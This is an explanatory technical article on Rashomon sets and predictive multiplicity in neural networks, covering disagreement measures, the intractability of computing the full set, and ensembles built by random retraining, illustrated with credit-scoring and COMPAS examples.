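# Rashomon sets of neural networks: approximating the set of near-optimal models by retraining, dropout and adversarial weight perturbation

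## Near-optimal models and how their disagreement is measured

A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform almost equally well on a task. These models can have nearly the same average error and still make different predictions for an individual case. Suppose a bank trains two credit models on the same loan records, and both are about 75% accurate. The first model gives one applicant a 62% chance of repaying, and the second gives 44%. If the bank lends at 50% and above, the applicant gets the loan under the first model but not under the second, and the bank can't choose between the models on accuracy.

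An applicant who is refused a loan has a fair complaint if an equally accurate model would have approved it. US laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to justify refusals, and *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this is harder when such a model exists. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this situation a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022, a phrase that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also uses.

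### The Rashomon set

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses to a violent incident agree in court on the facts but tell very different stories about them. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a similar effect in models. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new small random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima (settings of the weights at which training comes to rest). All had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data. The effect also occurs in linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best. Breiman sketched three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them.

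Breiman worried about how to explain which variables matter when the three equations fit equally well. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, focused instead on predictions, because predictions in lending or criminal justice directly affect people. The first problem can occur without the second, since two classifiers may rely on different variables and still classify every case in the data the same way. Model multiplicity is the existence of several different models with nearly equal performance. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which those models disagree about individual inputs.

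A precise definition needs four ingredients. The hypothesis space, written $\mathcal{H}$, contains all the models a given architecture can express, one for each setting of its weights. The loss $L$ scores a model on a dataset, and lower is better. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave 0.9 to what actually happened pays about 0.11 for that case, and one that gave 0.1 pays about 2.30. The reference model $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the trained model against whose loss all the others are compared. Last comes the Rashomon parameter ε, the extra loss a model may have and still count as near-optimal. The Rashomon set is then

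$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{\,h\in\mathcal{H} : L(h)\le L(h_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The condition sets only an upper limit on loss, so a model with lower loss than the reference also belongs to the set. The textbook reference is the model with the lowest possible loss, but for neural networks, *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever network ordinary training produced, and a better one may exist. Notation also varies. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) first defines the set as all models with loss at most ε, and later splits that limit into the reference model's loss plus a margin. From here on, ε means the margin.

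Marx and colleagues allow a margin because the best model on the training data may not be the best in use, so a tiny difference in training error is a poor reason to rule out another model.

### Four measures of disagreement

The table below is an invented example. Each score is a model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. The loss and accuracy figures come from a much larger test set that includes these five applicants. With ε = 0.02, the set contains any model with a loss up to 0.520, so all four models qualify.

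| | A (reference) | B | C | D | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Applicant 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Applicant 4 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.57 |
| Applicant 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| Loss | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.518 | |
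| Accuracy | 76.0% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 76.1% | |

Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one near-optimal model changes the predicted class. Model C reverses the decision on applicant 2 (the person from the opening example), models B and D reverse it on applicant 3, and D also reverses it on applicant 4. The decision changes for three of the five applicants, so ambiguity is 60%.

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that changes when the reference model is swapped for one other near-optimal model. B changes one decision, C one, and D two, so discrepancy is 40%. Marx and colleagues, who introduced both measures, define them with almost the same formula. With $\hat y_h(x_i)$ for the class that model $h$ predicts for input $x_i$,

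$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_h(x_i)\ne\hat y_{\text{ref}}(x_i)],\qquad
\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_h(x_i)\ne\hat y_{\text{ref}}(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity takes the maximum over models separately for each applicant, whereas discrepancy uses the single model that is worst for the whole group. Ambiguity is therefore never smaller than discrepancy, and it can be much larger. Hsu and Calmon give an example with 1,000 cases and a hypothesis space that contains, for each case, a classifier wrong on that case and right on the other 999. With a tolerance of one error in a thousand, ambiguity is 100%, while discrepancy measured against a perfect reference model is 0.1%.

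Accuracy puts a limit on discrepancy. With two classes, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two models' errors put together. Marx and colleagues turn this into a bound: discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error rate plus ε, with ε counted in error rate. A reference model that errs on 24% of cases, with a margin of one point, leaves room for 49% of predictions to change. One that errs on 2% leaves room for 5%. (The bound is attainable. They give four linear classifiers, each wrong on 25 of 100 points, any two of which disagree on exactly 50.)

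Disagreement on real data is well within the bound but still large. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed over 17% of predictions. The choice among such models affected the predictions of 44% of individuals. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* quotes an estimate of 69.4% for decision trees on the same dataset. The 44% and 69.4% figures measure ambiguity, which matters most to a defendant because it is the share of people whose outcome depends on which model is chosen.

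Both measures use only the models' decisions, which don't show how close a score was to the cut-off. Hsu and Calmon give the example of two models that score the same case 0.49 and 0.51. The models hardly differ, but thresholding gives them opposite decisions. The same happens with applicant 3. The four scores span 0.07 for both applicant 1 and applicant 3, but only applicant 3 counts towards ambiguity, because only that applicant's scores fall on both sides of 0.50. If the cut-off were 0.90, the models would disagree on applicant 1 instead.

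Thresholding scores into yes-or-no predictions can also hide disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two classifiers with log-losses of 0.41 and 0.42 that make identical predictions on every point after thresholding, although one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. This difference would matter to a doctor or judge who reads the score itself.

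Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore propose the viable prediction range, the lowest and highest score that near-optimal models give to one input, shown in the last column of the table. Applicant 4 has the widest range, 0.30 to 0.57. There may be values within a range that no model in the set produces. They also redefine ambiguity and discrepancy for scores, so that a prediction conflicts when it differs from the reference score by at least a chosen amount. With that amount at 0.10, applicants 2 and 4 conflict and applicant 3 no longer does, so ambiguity falls to 40% and discrepancy to 20%. The right amount depends on the use, since a shift that is harmless in one clinic may change the treatment in another. The spread is also large by this kind of measure. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* cites scores varying by more than 10% on 82 to 100% of samples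 across three tabular datasets.

A range is easy to read when there are two classes. With ten it takes ten ranges per input, and Hsu and Calmon wanted one number. Rashomon Capacity is a measure, from 1 to the number of classes, of how far near-optimal models' scores for one input spread. The calculation treats each model's output $h(x)$ as a probability distribution over the classes. Give each model in the set a weight, then find the central distribution $q$ that lies closest, on weighted average, to all the outputs. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Choose the weights $P$ that make this average distance as large as possible, and raise 2 to the result:

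$$\text{Capacity}(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

The name Rashomon Capacity comes from the metric's exponent, which is the capacity of a channel in information theory. Rashomon Capacity is 1 when every model gives the same scores, and equals the number of classes when, for each class, some model assigns that class with certainty.

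Hsu and Calmon give an example with two classes. In one set, three models give the first class scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and in the other, two models give it 0.85 and 0.10. The Capacity formula yields about 1.01 for the three models and about 1.37 for the two. The middle model of the three has no effect, because with two classes the two extreme scores determine the Capacity. Hsu and Calmon prove that, in general, the calculation needs no more models than there are classes. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports experiments in which larger Rashomon sets did not necessarily have more predictive disagreement.

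A gap between scores of 0.85 and 0.10 would change the decision on most loan applications, but it raises Capacity only from 1 to 1.37, out of a maximum of 2. Hsu and Calmon concede that the number can look small when the scores already differ a great deal. Capacity does handle the problem of the cut-off well. For applicant 3, it is 1.00 to two decimals on the raw scores and 2 on the thresholded decisions. They recommend reporting both, which seems right, because the bank acts on the decision and the score shows how flimsy that decision was.

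Adding models to the set can never decrease any of the four measures. For neural networks, researchers compute these measures on an empirical Rashomon set, a finite collection of models found by retraining, dropout noise or adversarial changes to the weights, so the results are lower bounds on the values for the full set.

### What ε is measured in

The margin of 0.02 in the table is an absolute amount of loss. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) also sets ε as an absolute amount, on a training objective that may include a penalty for large weights. Breiman's "within 1%" was a percentage of the loss. Marx and colleagues measure ε in error rate, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues let the user choose the metric, including how well a model ranks people by risk or how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. DIVERSE penalises candidates for their percentage increase in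 loss during its search, but formally defines the set with an absolute margin.

These choices change who is in the set. Applied to the same four models, three reasonable-looking conditions give this:

| Condition | Models in the set | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at most 0.02 above A's | A, B, C, D | 60% | 40% |
| Loss at most 2% above A's | A, B, C | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy at most one point below A's | A, B, D | 40% | 40% |

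The percentage rule and the accuracy rule give the same ambiguity, but the first affects applicants 2 and 3 and the second affects applicants 3 and 4. Model D is slightly more accurate than the reference but has a clearly higher loss, which can happen because cross-entropy also penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. The gap between an absolute and a percentage margin widens as models improve. If the reference network has a loss of 0.01, a 2% margin allows an increase of 0.0002, while an absolute margin of 0.02 allows networks with up to three times the loss.

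Hsu and Calmon suggest a principled way to choose the size of ε, though not its unit. They take it from a confidence interval around the reference model's loss, which can be estimated by recomputing the loss on many random resamples of the data. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so a hundred times more data allows an ε about ten times smaller. Marx and colleagues prefer to compute ambiguity and discrepancy for every ε and plot the curves, so readers can see whether a small change in ε would change the finding.

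Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and object that most studies judge near-equality by loss alone, although developers also choose models on other grounds. They place two models in the same Rashomon set when the models are close on every metric the developer cares about, with a separate tolerance for each metric. Removing models from a complete Rashomon set can never raise ambiguity, but *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found more multiplicity after tightening the criteria in an experiment on job applicants. This could happen because each set in the experiment held only 20 trained networks. The 20 networks that pass a stricter test are a different 20, and they may happen to disagree more.

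## Why the full set cannot be computed for a neural network

For some kinds of model, researchers can write down the whole Rashomon set or list its members. Comparing neural networks with these models shows which features of a network prevent this, and they are not always the features given in papers.

### Models whose set is known

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. Its loss is the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights:

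$$L(w)=\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the inputs for one case, and $y$ holds the correct answers. The best weights $w^*$ solve the linear equations $(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,w^*=X^\top y$. To find the other members of the set, move from $w^*$ to $w^*+\delta$ and expand the loss. The terms that are linear in δ add up to $2\delta^\top[(X^\top X+\lambda I)w^*-X^\top y]$, which is zero by the equations for $w^*$. Only the quadratic terms remain, so the extra loss is exactly $\delta^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)\delta$. A model belongs to the set when this is at most ε:

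$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{\,w : (w-w^*)^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)(w-w^*)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, centred on $w^*$. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) also give its volume in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. The ellipsoid extends $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(\sigma^2+\lambda)}$ from the centre along each axis, where σ measures how much the data vary in that direction. The less the data vary in a direction, the further the weights can move along it without raising the loss much. The answers $y$ affect the ellipsoid's centre but not its size or shape.

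The ellipsoid contains infinitely many models, but questions about all of them still have exact answers. For an input $x$, the predictions run from the lowest to the highest value of

$$x^\top w^*\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon\,x^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x}.$$

Suppose a model has two input features, $X^\top X+\lambda I$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and ε = 1. The first weight can then differ from its value in the best model by at most 0.1, and the second by at most 0.5. If the best model predicts 4 for the input (1, 1), the near-optimal models predict anything from 3.49 to 4.51, and this range can be computed without examining any model other than the best one.

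Decision trees have no such formula. A tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same prediction to all cases that end at the same leaf. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 30,000 years. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, nevertheless found every tree in the Rashomon set on several real datasets.

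The program TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, and it builds trees piece by piece. Some leaves of a half-built tree are final, so their mistakes remain whatever the program adds elsewhere. If those mistakes and the leaf penalties already exceed the limit for the Rashomon set, no completed version of the tree can qualify, and the program discards all of them at once. For example, if the best tree scores 0.30 and the margin is 10%, the limit is 0.33. A half-built tree with four leaves, a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and final leaves that misclassify 30% of the data already scores 0.34, so no tree that extends it can be in the set.

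TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees on Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, in 46 seconds. BART, a Bayesian method that samples trees, produced 488 distinct trees in the same time. Xin and colleagues also tried three methods that fit trees to many subsets of the data, and most of the trees from all four methods weren't good enough to be in the Rashomon set. They concluded that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set, and that they could not have known this without the complete list. No complete list exists for neural networks, so the same check can't be made for them.

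Computing the full set is hard even for decision trees. On the COMPAS data, with a 15% margin and a weak leaf penalty, the set holds 10¹² trees, too many to store one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) still describes the memory and time requirements as immense, and its faster algorithm finds almost all of the set rather than all of it.

Sparse generalised additive models lie between these two cases. Such a model adds up a separate step-shaped curve for each variable, with a penalty on the number of steps. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, point out that the set has no formula when the task is classification. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, however, the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. The set is then convex too: the straight line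 between any two members stays inside it. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside this region. They start from the second-order approximation of the loss around its minimum,

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For ridge regression this approximation is exact. For the additive models it is only a starting point, and gradient steps then enlarge the ellipsoid while penalising any part of it that sticks out of the true set. The result captures most of the set and few models outside it. A model with fewer steps is one in which neighbouring steps have equal heights, so slicing the ellipsoid gives an approximate set for it as well. (*ElliCE* applies an ellipsoid to neural networks, though only around one trained network.)

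### The case against computing it for networks

Recent papers mostly assume that the full set cannot be computed, without explaining why. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the search for all the models "computationally infeasible", and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* calls the exact set "generally intractable". Hsu and Calmon give reasons, and results on the complexity of training provide more.

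A network's weights are real numbers, so its Rashomon set is a continuous region. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, every sufficiently small change to the reference model's weights keeps the loss within ε of the reference loss, so the set contains infinitely many models. These models cannot all be listed, but it may still be possible to describe the set exactly, as the ellipsoid does for ridge regression.

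The shape of the region is a more serious problem. In a network the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so the loss is not bowl-shaped. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can compute $a\cdot\max(0,bx)$, where max(0, ·) is the ReLU function common in real networks. If it is trained on the single case $x=1$, $y=1$ with squared error, the loss for positive $b$ is $(ab-1)^2$, so the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit perfectly. Their average, (1.25, 1.25), predicts 1.56 and has a loss of 0.32. With ε = 0.01 the set is the curved strip in which $ab$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and an ellipsoid that stays inside the strip misses most of it. This strip has a formula because the network has only two weights and one data point, but no one knows a formula for the set when there are thousands of each.

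Poor minima also hinder the search. Hsu and Calmon write that the number of local minima (settings that no small change improves) determines the size of a network's Rashomon set and grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They cite *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995). Auer and colleagues construct $n$ training examples for which the squared error of a single neuron with $d$ inputs and a logistic output (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) has $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ local minima. Ten examples with two inputs give 25 minima, and 100 examples with ten inputs give ten billion.

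The construction works because this loss levels off. Each example's loss is almost flat far from the dip it creates, so dips created by other examples remain there. Placing the examples at very different scales gives one dip per example. If each example also has only one non-zero input, the total loss is a sum of losses that each depend on a single weight, and choosing one dip from each gives a local minimum of the total.

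This theorem supports less than Hsu and Calmon draw from it, because it concerns specially constructed data, and Auer and colleagues leave open whether natural data ever behave this way. They also show that a single neuron trained with cross-entropy has a convex loss and therefore no poor local minima. Networks with hidden layers do have them, as *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) shows. However, a minimum belongs to the Rashomon set only if its loss is within ε of the reference model's, and one broad minimum can hold more of the set than many narrow ones. The number of minima therefore does not determine the size of the set. It matters for the search, because gradient descent can stop in a poor minimum and good regions may lie far apart.

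The boundary of the Rashomon set is a level set, the collection of all points at which a function takes one particular value. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, ask how many times one must evaluate a function of $d$ variables to map such a boundary. Their map must include every point of the level set and no point where the function is more than a chosen accuracy η away from the target value. In the worst case the number of evaluations is of the order of

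$$(1/\eta)^{d/\beta},$$

where β, at most 2, measures how smooth the function is. They prove that except at the function's highest and lowest values, a level set has $d-1$ dimensions, so there is a lot of boundary to cover. A credit network with five inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 71 weights and biases. With η = 0.1 the formula gives about 10⁷¹ evaluations if β = 1 and over 10³⁵ if β = 2.

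Those numbers apply to the worst function of a given smoothness and to methods that use only the function's values. Training a network also uses gradients, and a network's loss is not the worst possible function. Ridge regression with 71 weights also has a 70-dimensional boundary, but one matrix describes it. High dimension therefore makes the problem hopeless only when there is no structure to exploit, and nobody has found structure in neural networks that makes the full set computable.

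Sampling weights at random does not work either, because near-optimal models are too rare. Semenova and colleagues estimated what share of depth-seven decision trees is near-optimal. Even where they found this share to be large, it was about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹, so they had to sample near good trees instead. When Hsu and Calmon estimated the share for neural networks, almost every estimate was zero.

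### Hard to train, hard to certify

The textbook definition of the Rashomon set includes every model whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss. That lowest loss can be calculated directly for ridge regression and found by search for sparse trees. But training a neural network doesn't prove that the loss it reaches is the lowest possible.

Results in complexity theory suggest that no general method will supply that proof. A set of good models with a fixed loss limit has members only if some weights bring the network's total training error down to that limit, γ. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is NP-hard even when each case has only two inputs. NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

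With two outputs as well as two inputs, the problem is probably harder still. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that the question above is then exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. This level of difficulty is called ∃ℝ, for "existential theory of the reals". Many NP-complete problems have good general-purpose solvers, but the known exact methods for ∃ℝ take time at least exponential in the number of variables. The paper also shows that some training sets of whole numbers have a perfect fit only at irrational weights, which no computer can store exactly as decimals. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) adds that for some other activation functions the question may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could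 answer it in every case.

These are all worst-case results, and the networks people train in practice are often easy to train. Bertschinger and colleagues note that gradient descent can train networks with millions of neurons, although usually without guarantees. They also note that a network with more hidden units than data points can fit every point exactly, provided that no two identical inputs have different target outputs, so the lowest training loss is known in that case.

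The unknown minimum also matters less when ε is measured from a reference model, which is the reason for doing so. The bank's limit stays at 0.520 whether or not a network with a loss of 0.470 exists. Under the textbook definition, finding such a network would lower the limit to 0.490 and exclude model A, whose loss is 0.500. With the fixed limit, checking whether a network belongs to the set takes one pass through the data.

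(Hsu and Calmon describe a different unknown: the smallest achievable loss on new cases, which a finite test set can only estimate. Better optimisation would not remove that one, and it affects ridge regression just as much.)

Once the reference is fixed, the hardness theorems no longer apply directly, because the set is known to have a member. One can still ask, for example, whether any network in the set refuses applicant 1. This amounts to asking whether some weights satisfy two inequalities, one for the loss and one for the applicant's score. The theorems don't show how hard this question is. No known method answers it for networks in general, and a failed search does not prove that no such network exists.

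### Many weights, one function

The set is enormous partly because many different weights give the same model. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. The credit network's ten hidden units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so each point in weight space generally has that many equivalents. ReLU networks have a further symmetry. In the tiny example, doubling $b$ and halving $a$ doesn't change the function, and all the weights on the curve $ab=1$ give the same model.

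Semenova and colleagues warn that volume in weight space can mislead because different weights can express the same function. For example, a linear model that contains both age in years and age in days can express one dependence on age in infinitely many ways. They suggest counting the distinct patterns of predictions on the data instead, so that all models that make identical decisions count as one.

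This removes the duplicates, but the remaining set is still enormous. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two classes, a reference model that classifies all of them correctly, and a margin of one percentage point of error. If the hypothesis space is flexible enough to produce any pattern of predictions, the set includes every pattern with at most ten mistakes, which is about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns. A network with more than 1,000 hidden units is this flexible, by the exact-fit result that Bertschinger and colleagues recall.

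Hsu and Calmon's earlier example, in which ambiguity is 100%, applies to such a network even when cross-entropy sets the limit, at least on the cases used to measure the loss. A wide enough network can match the reference model's scores exactly on every case but one, and move that one score just across 0.50. If the reference model was right about that case, the average cross-entropy rises by at most 0.693/1,000, or about 0.0007, and if it was wrong, the loss falls. So once ε exceeds 0.0007, for each case some near-optimal network reverses the decision. The full set therefore contains not only the networks a bank might plausibly have trained, but also networks that have memorised a different answer for one person, which ordinary training would hardly ever produce. This would make a complete Rashomon set less useful for a very flexible network than for a sparse tree.

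Good regions may also be less isolated from one another than the many separate minima suggest. In the tiny example, the straight line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) leaves the set, but the curve $ab=1$ connects the two points at zero loss. Auer and colleagues prove that when a single neuron can fit its data perfectly, a straight line of zero error connects any two minima. For deep networks, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained bent or curved paths between separately trained networks and found that the loss along these paths stayed nearly as low as at the ends.

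This weakens the argument from local minima. If a path connects two good networks without a large rise in loss, a search that starts from one trained network isn't necessarily confined to a small region. But even a small rise in loss may exceed a strict ε, and a path between two known networks covers very little of a space with millions of dimensions. It doesn't show where the boundary of the Rashomon set lies or which networks near the boundary disagree most.

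### A few models per input would be enough

Disagreement among near-optimal models can be measured without the whole set. Discrepancy requires one model, ambiguity requires at most one per input, and the viable prediction range requires two per input. For $c$ classes, Rashomon Capacity requires at most $c$ models per input, even though its formula allows any weighting of infinitely many models.

Hsu and Calmon prove this with Carathéodory's theorem, by which any weighted average of points in a $D$-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most $D+1$ of those points. The scores for $c$ classes add up to 1, so they lie in $c-1$ dimensions, and $c$ points are enough. The published proof has a gap because it applies the theorem to the individual scores, and different scores may need different groups of $c$ models. The argument works when applied to the central distribution instead.

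Let $P^*$ be the weighting that gives the largest average distance (assuming that there is a largest), and let $q^*$ be the weighted average of the scores, which is also the centre that the formula asks for. Every model with positive weight must lie at the same distance $C(x)$ from $q^*$, because otherwise shifting some weight to a more distant model would increase the average distance. By Carathéodory's theorem, $q^*$ is also a weighted average of the scores of at most $c$ of these models. If we keep only those models, with their new weights, the centre doesn't move and each model is still at distance $C(x)$, so the Capacity is unchanged.

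For 1,000 loan applicants and two classes, at most 2,000 networks would give the exact Rashomon Capacity of every applicant, and some of the networks would be used for many applicants. On COMPAS, Hsu and Calmon started with 163 trained networks and picked from them one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised the average Capacity most. Ten networks captured most of the spread in scores.

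The obstacle is therefore finding the right few networks, rather than storage. This means pushing one applicant's score as far as possible without exceeding the loss limit, and then knowing that no other network within that limit would push it further. For simpler models, this is feasible without listing the set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "enumeration-free" methods of this kind, and Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear classifiers by mixed integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For neural networks, gradient steps can push the score but can't show that it can go no further.

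### The empirical Rashomon set

Researchers therefore work with an empirical Rashomon set, which Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, write as $m$ models under the usual loss condition:

$$\mathcal{R}^m(\varepsilon)=\{\,h_1,\dots,h_m\in\mathcal{H} : L(h_i)\le L(h_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

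Every member of this collection also belongs to the full set $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$, and for measures built on a maximum, this is all one needs to prove that the estimate can't be too high. For any number $f(h)$ that depends on the model,

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{R}^m(\varepsilon)}f(h)\;\le\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}f(h),$$

because the right-hand side considers all the models on the left and others besides. (The supremum, sup, is the maximum or, where no model quite reaches it, the value that models approach.) For discrepancy, $f(h)$ is the share of decisions that model $h$ changes. For ambiguity, the inequality holds for each input separately, so it holds for the average. For the viable prediction range, the highest score can only be too low and the lowest only too high, so the range comes out too narrow. For Rashomon Capacity, any weighting of the $m$ models is also a weighting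 of the full set that gives all other models zero.

In the table of credit models, a bank that had found only A and B would report an ambiguity of 20%. Adding C would raise the figure to 40%, and adding D as well would raise it to 60%. The bank could not tell from the 20% figure how much ambiguity it had missed. The size of the error depends on what the missing models predict, and adding more models of the same kind may not change the estimate.

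The proof assumes that both sets use the same loss limit. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measures ε from the best model in the pool for one set and from the best model that exists for the full set. Suppose the best network in the pool has a loss of 0.50, the best possible loss is 0.47 and ε is 0.02. The limit is then 0.52 for the pool and 0.49 for the full set, so no network in the pool belongs to the full set. The pool's networks may also disagree more than the true members do. Measuring ε from the same fixed reference model for both sets avoids this.

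Hsu and colleagues claim more broadly that any estimate from an empirical Rashomon set is an underestimate, and they conclude that of two such sets, the one with the higher estimates is the better approximation. The claim is false for the measures on their list that are averages, such as disagreement (the probability that two models drawn from the set give an input different decisions) and the variance of the scores.

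Imagine a full set of ten models, nine of which score an applicant 0.60 while the tenth scores the same applicant 0.40. Someone finds two of them:

| | Share of pairs that disagree | Variance of the scores | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of ten models | 9 of 45 pairs, or 20% | 0.0036 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Two models found, scoring 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 of 1 pair, or 100% | 0.0100 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
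| Two models found, both scoring 0.60 | 0 of 1 pair, or 0% | 0 | 0.60 to 0.60 |

If the two models include the odd one out, the disagreement is five times too high and the variance almost three times too high. If they don't, both are too low. The range from lowest to highest is never too wide. Disagreement and variance are averages, so they depend on how often each kind of model appears in the ensemble. A method that deliberately looks for extreme models will therefore give a high disagreement, but not a more accurate one.

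It also isn't obvious what the true average over the full set is, because the set is infinite and the average depends on how much each model counts. Counting equal volumes of weight space equally would favour functions that many different weights can express. Random retraining favours the networks that training produces often, and dropout noise uses another weighting. Two ensembles can therefore give different variances and both be accurate, because they estimate different averages.

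## Ensembles built by random retraining

The most direct way to collect near-optimal networks is to train the same architecture repeatedly. Breiman did this with his 100 small networks, which differed only in their starting weights. Random retraining also sets a limit on the loss and keeps only the networks that stay within it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the training data, the architecture and the training settings.
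2. Train a reference model and measure its loss. The limit is this loss plus ε.
3. Pick a new random seed (the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices) and train again from scratch.
4. Measure the new network's loss on the same data as the reference model's.
5. Keep the network if its loss is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the ensemble is large enough or the computing budget runs out.

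Suppose models B, C and D in the credit example came from retraining model A. All three belong to the Rashomon set because their losses are under the limit of 0.520, but a run that ended with a loss of 0.531 would not.

Researchers choose the reference model in different ways. Hsu and Calmon train all the networks first and then use the one with the lowest test loss, so a single run with an unusually low loss can change the ensemble. If the bank's next run reached a loss of 0.493, the limit would fall to 0.513 and exclude D, which has a loss of 0.518 and is the only one of the four models that approves applicant 4. Turbal and colleagues fix the reference model in advance, but they measure loss on the training data, where a network can reach a low loss by memorising the answers.

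Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 networks on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and kept those with a loss below 0.685, close to the best network's loss of 0.68. The networks they kept gave one 58-year-old defendant with seven prior offences scores from 0.343 to 0.987.

A loss of 0.68, however, is barely better than the 0.693 of a constant model that gives every defendant a score of 0.5. In another experiment with larger values of ε, Hsu and Calmon found that 38% of COMPAS cases could receive conflicting predictions at ε = 0.05. If the best loss there was also about 0.68, the limit was loose enough to include the constant model, so the 38% is weak evidence of disagreement among good models.

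### What differs between runs

A new seed changes some parts of training and leaves others alone:

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Does standard practice vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers from which training starts | Yes |
| Data order | Which cases the network sees together, and when | Yes, if training uses small batches |
| Dropout during training | Which units training switches off at each step | Yes, if the network uses dropout |
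| Training data | Which cases are in the training set | Usually not |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data | Usually not |
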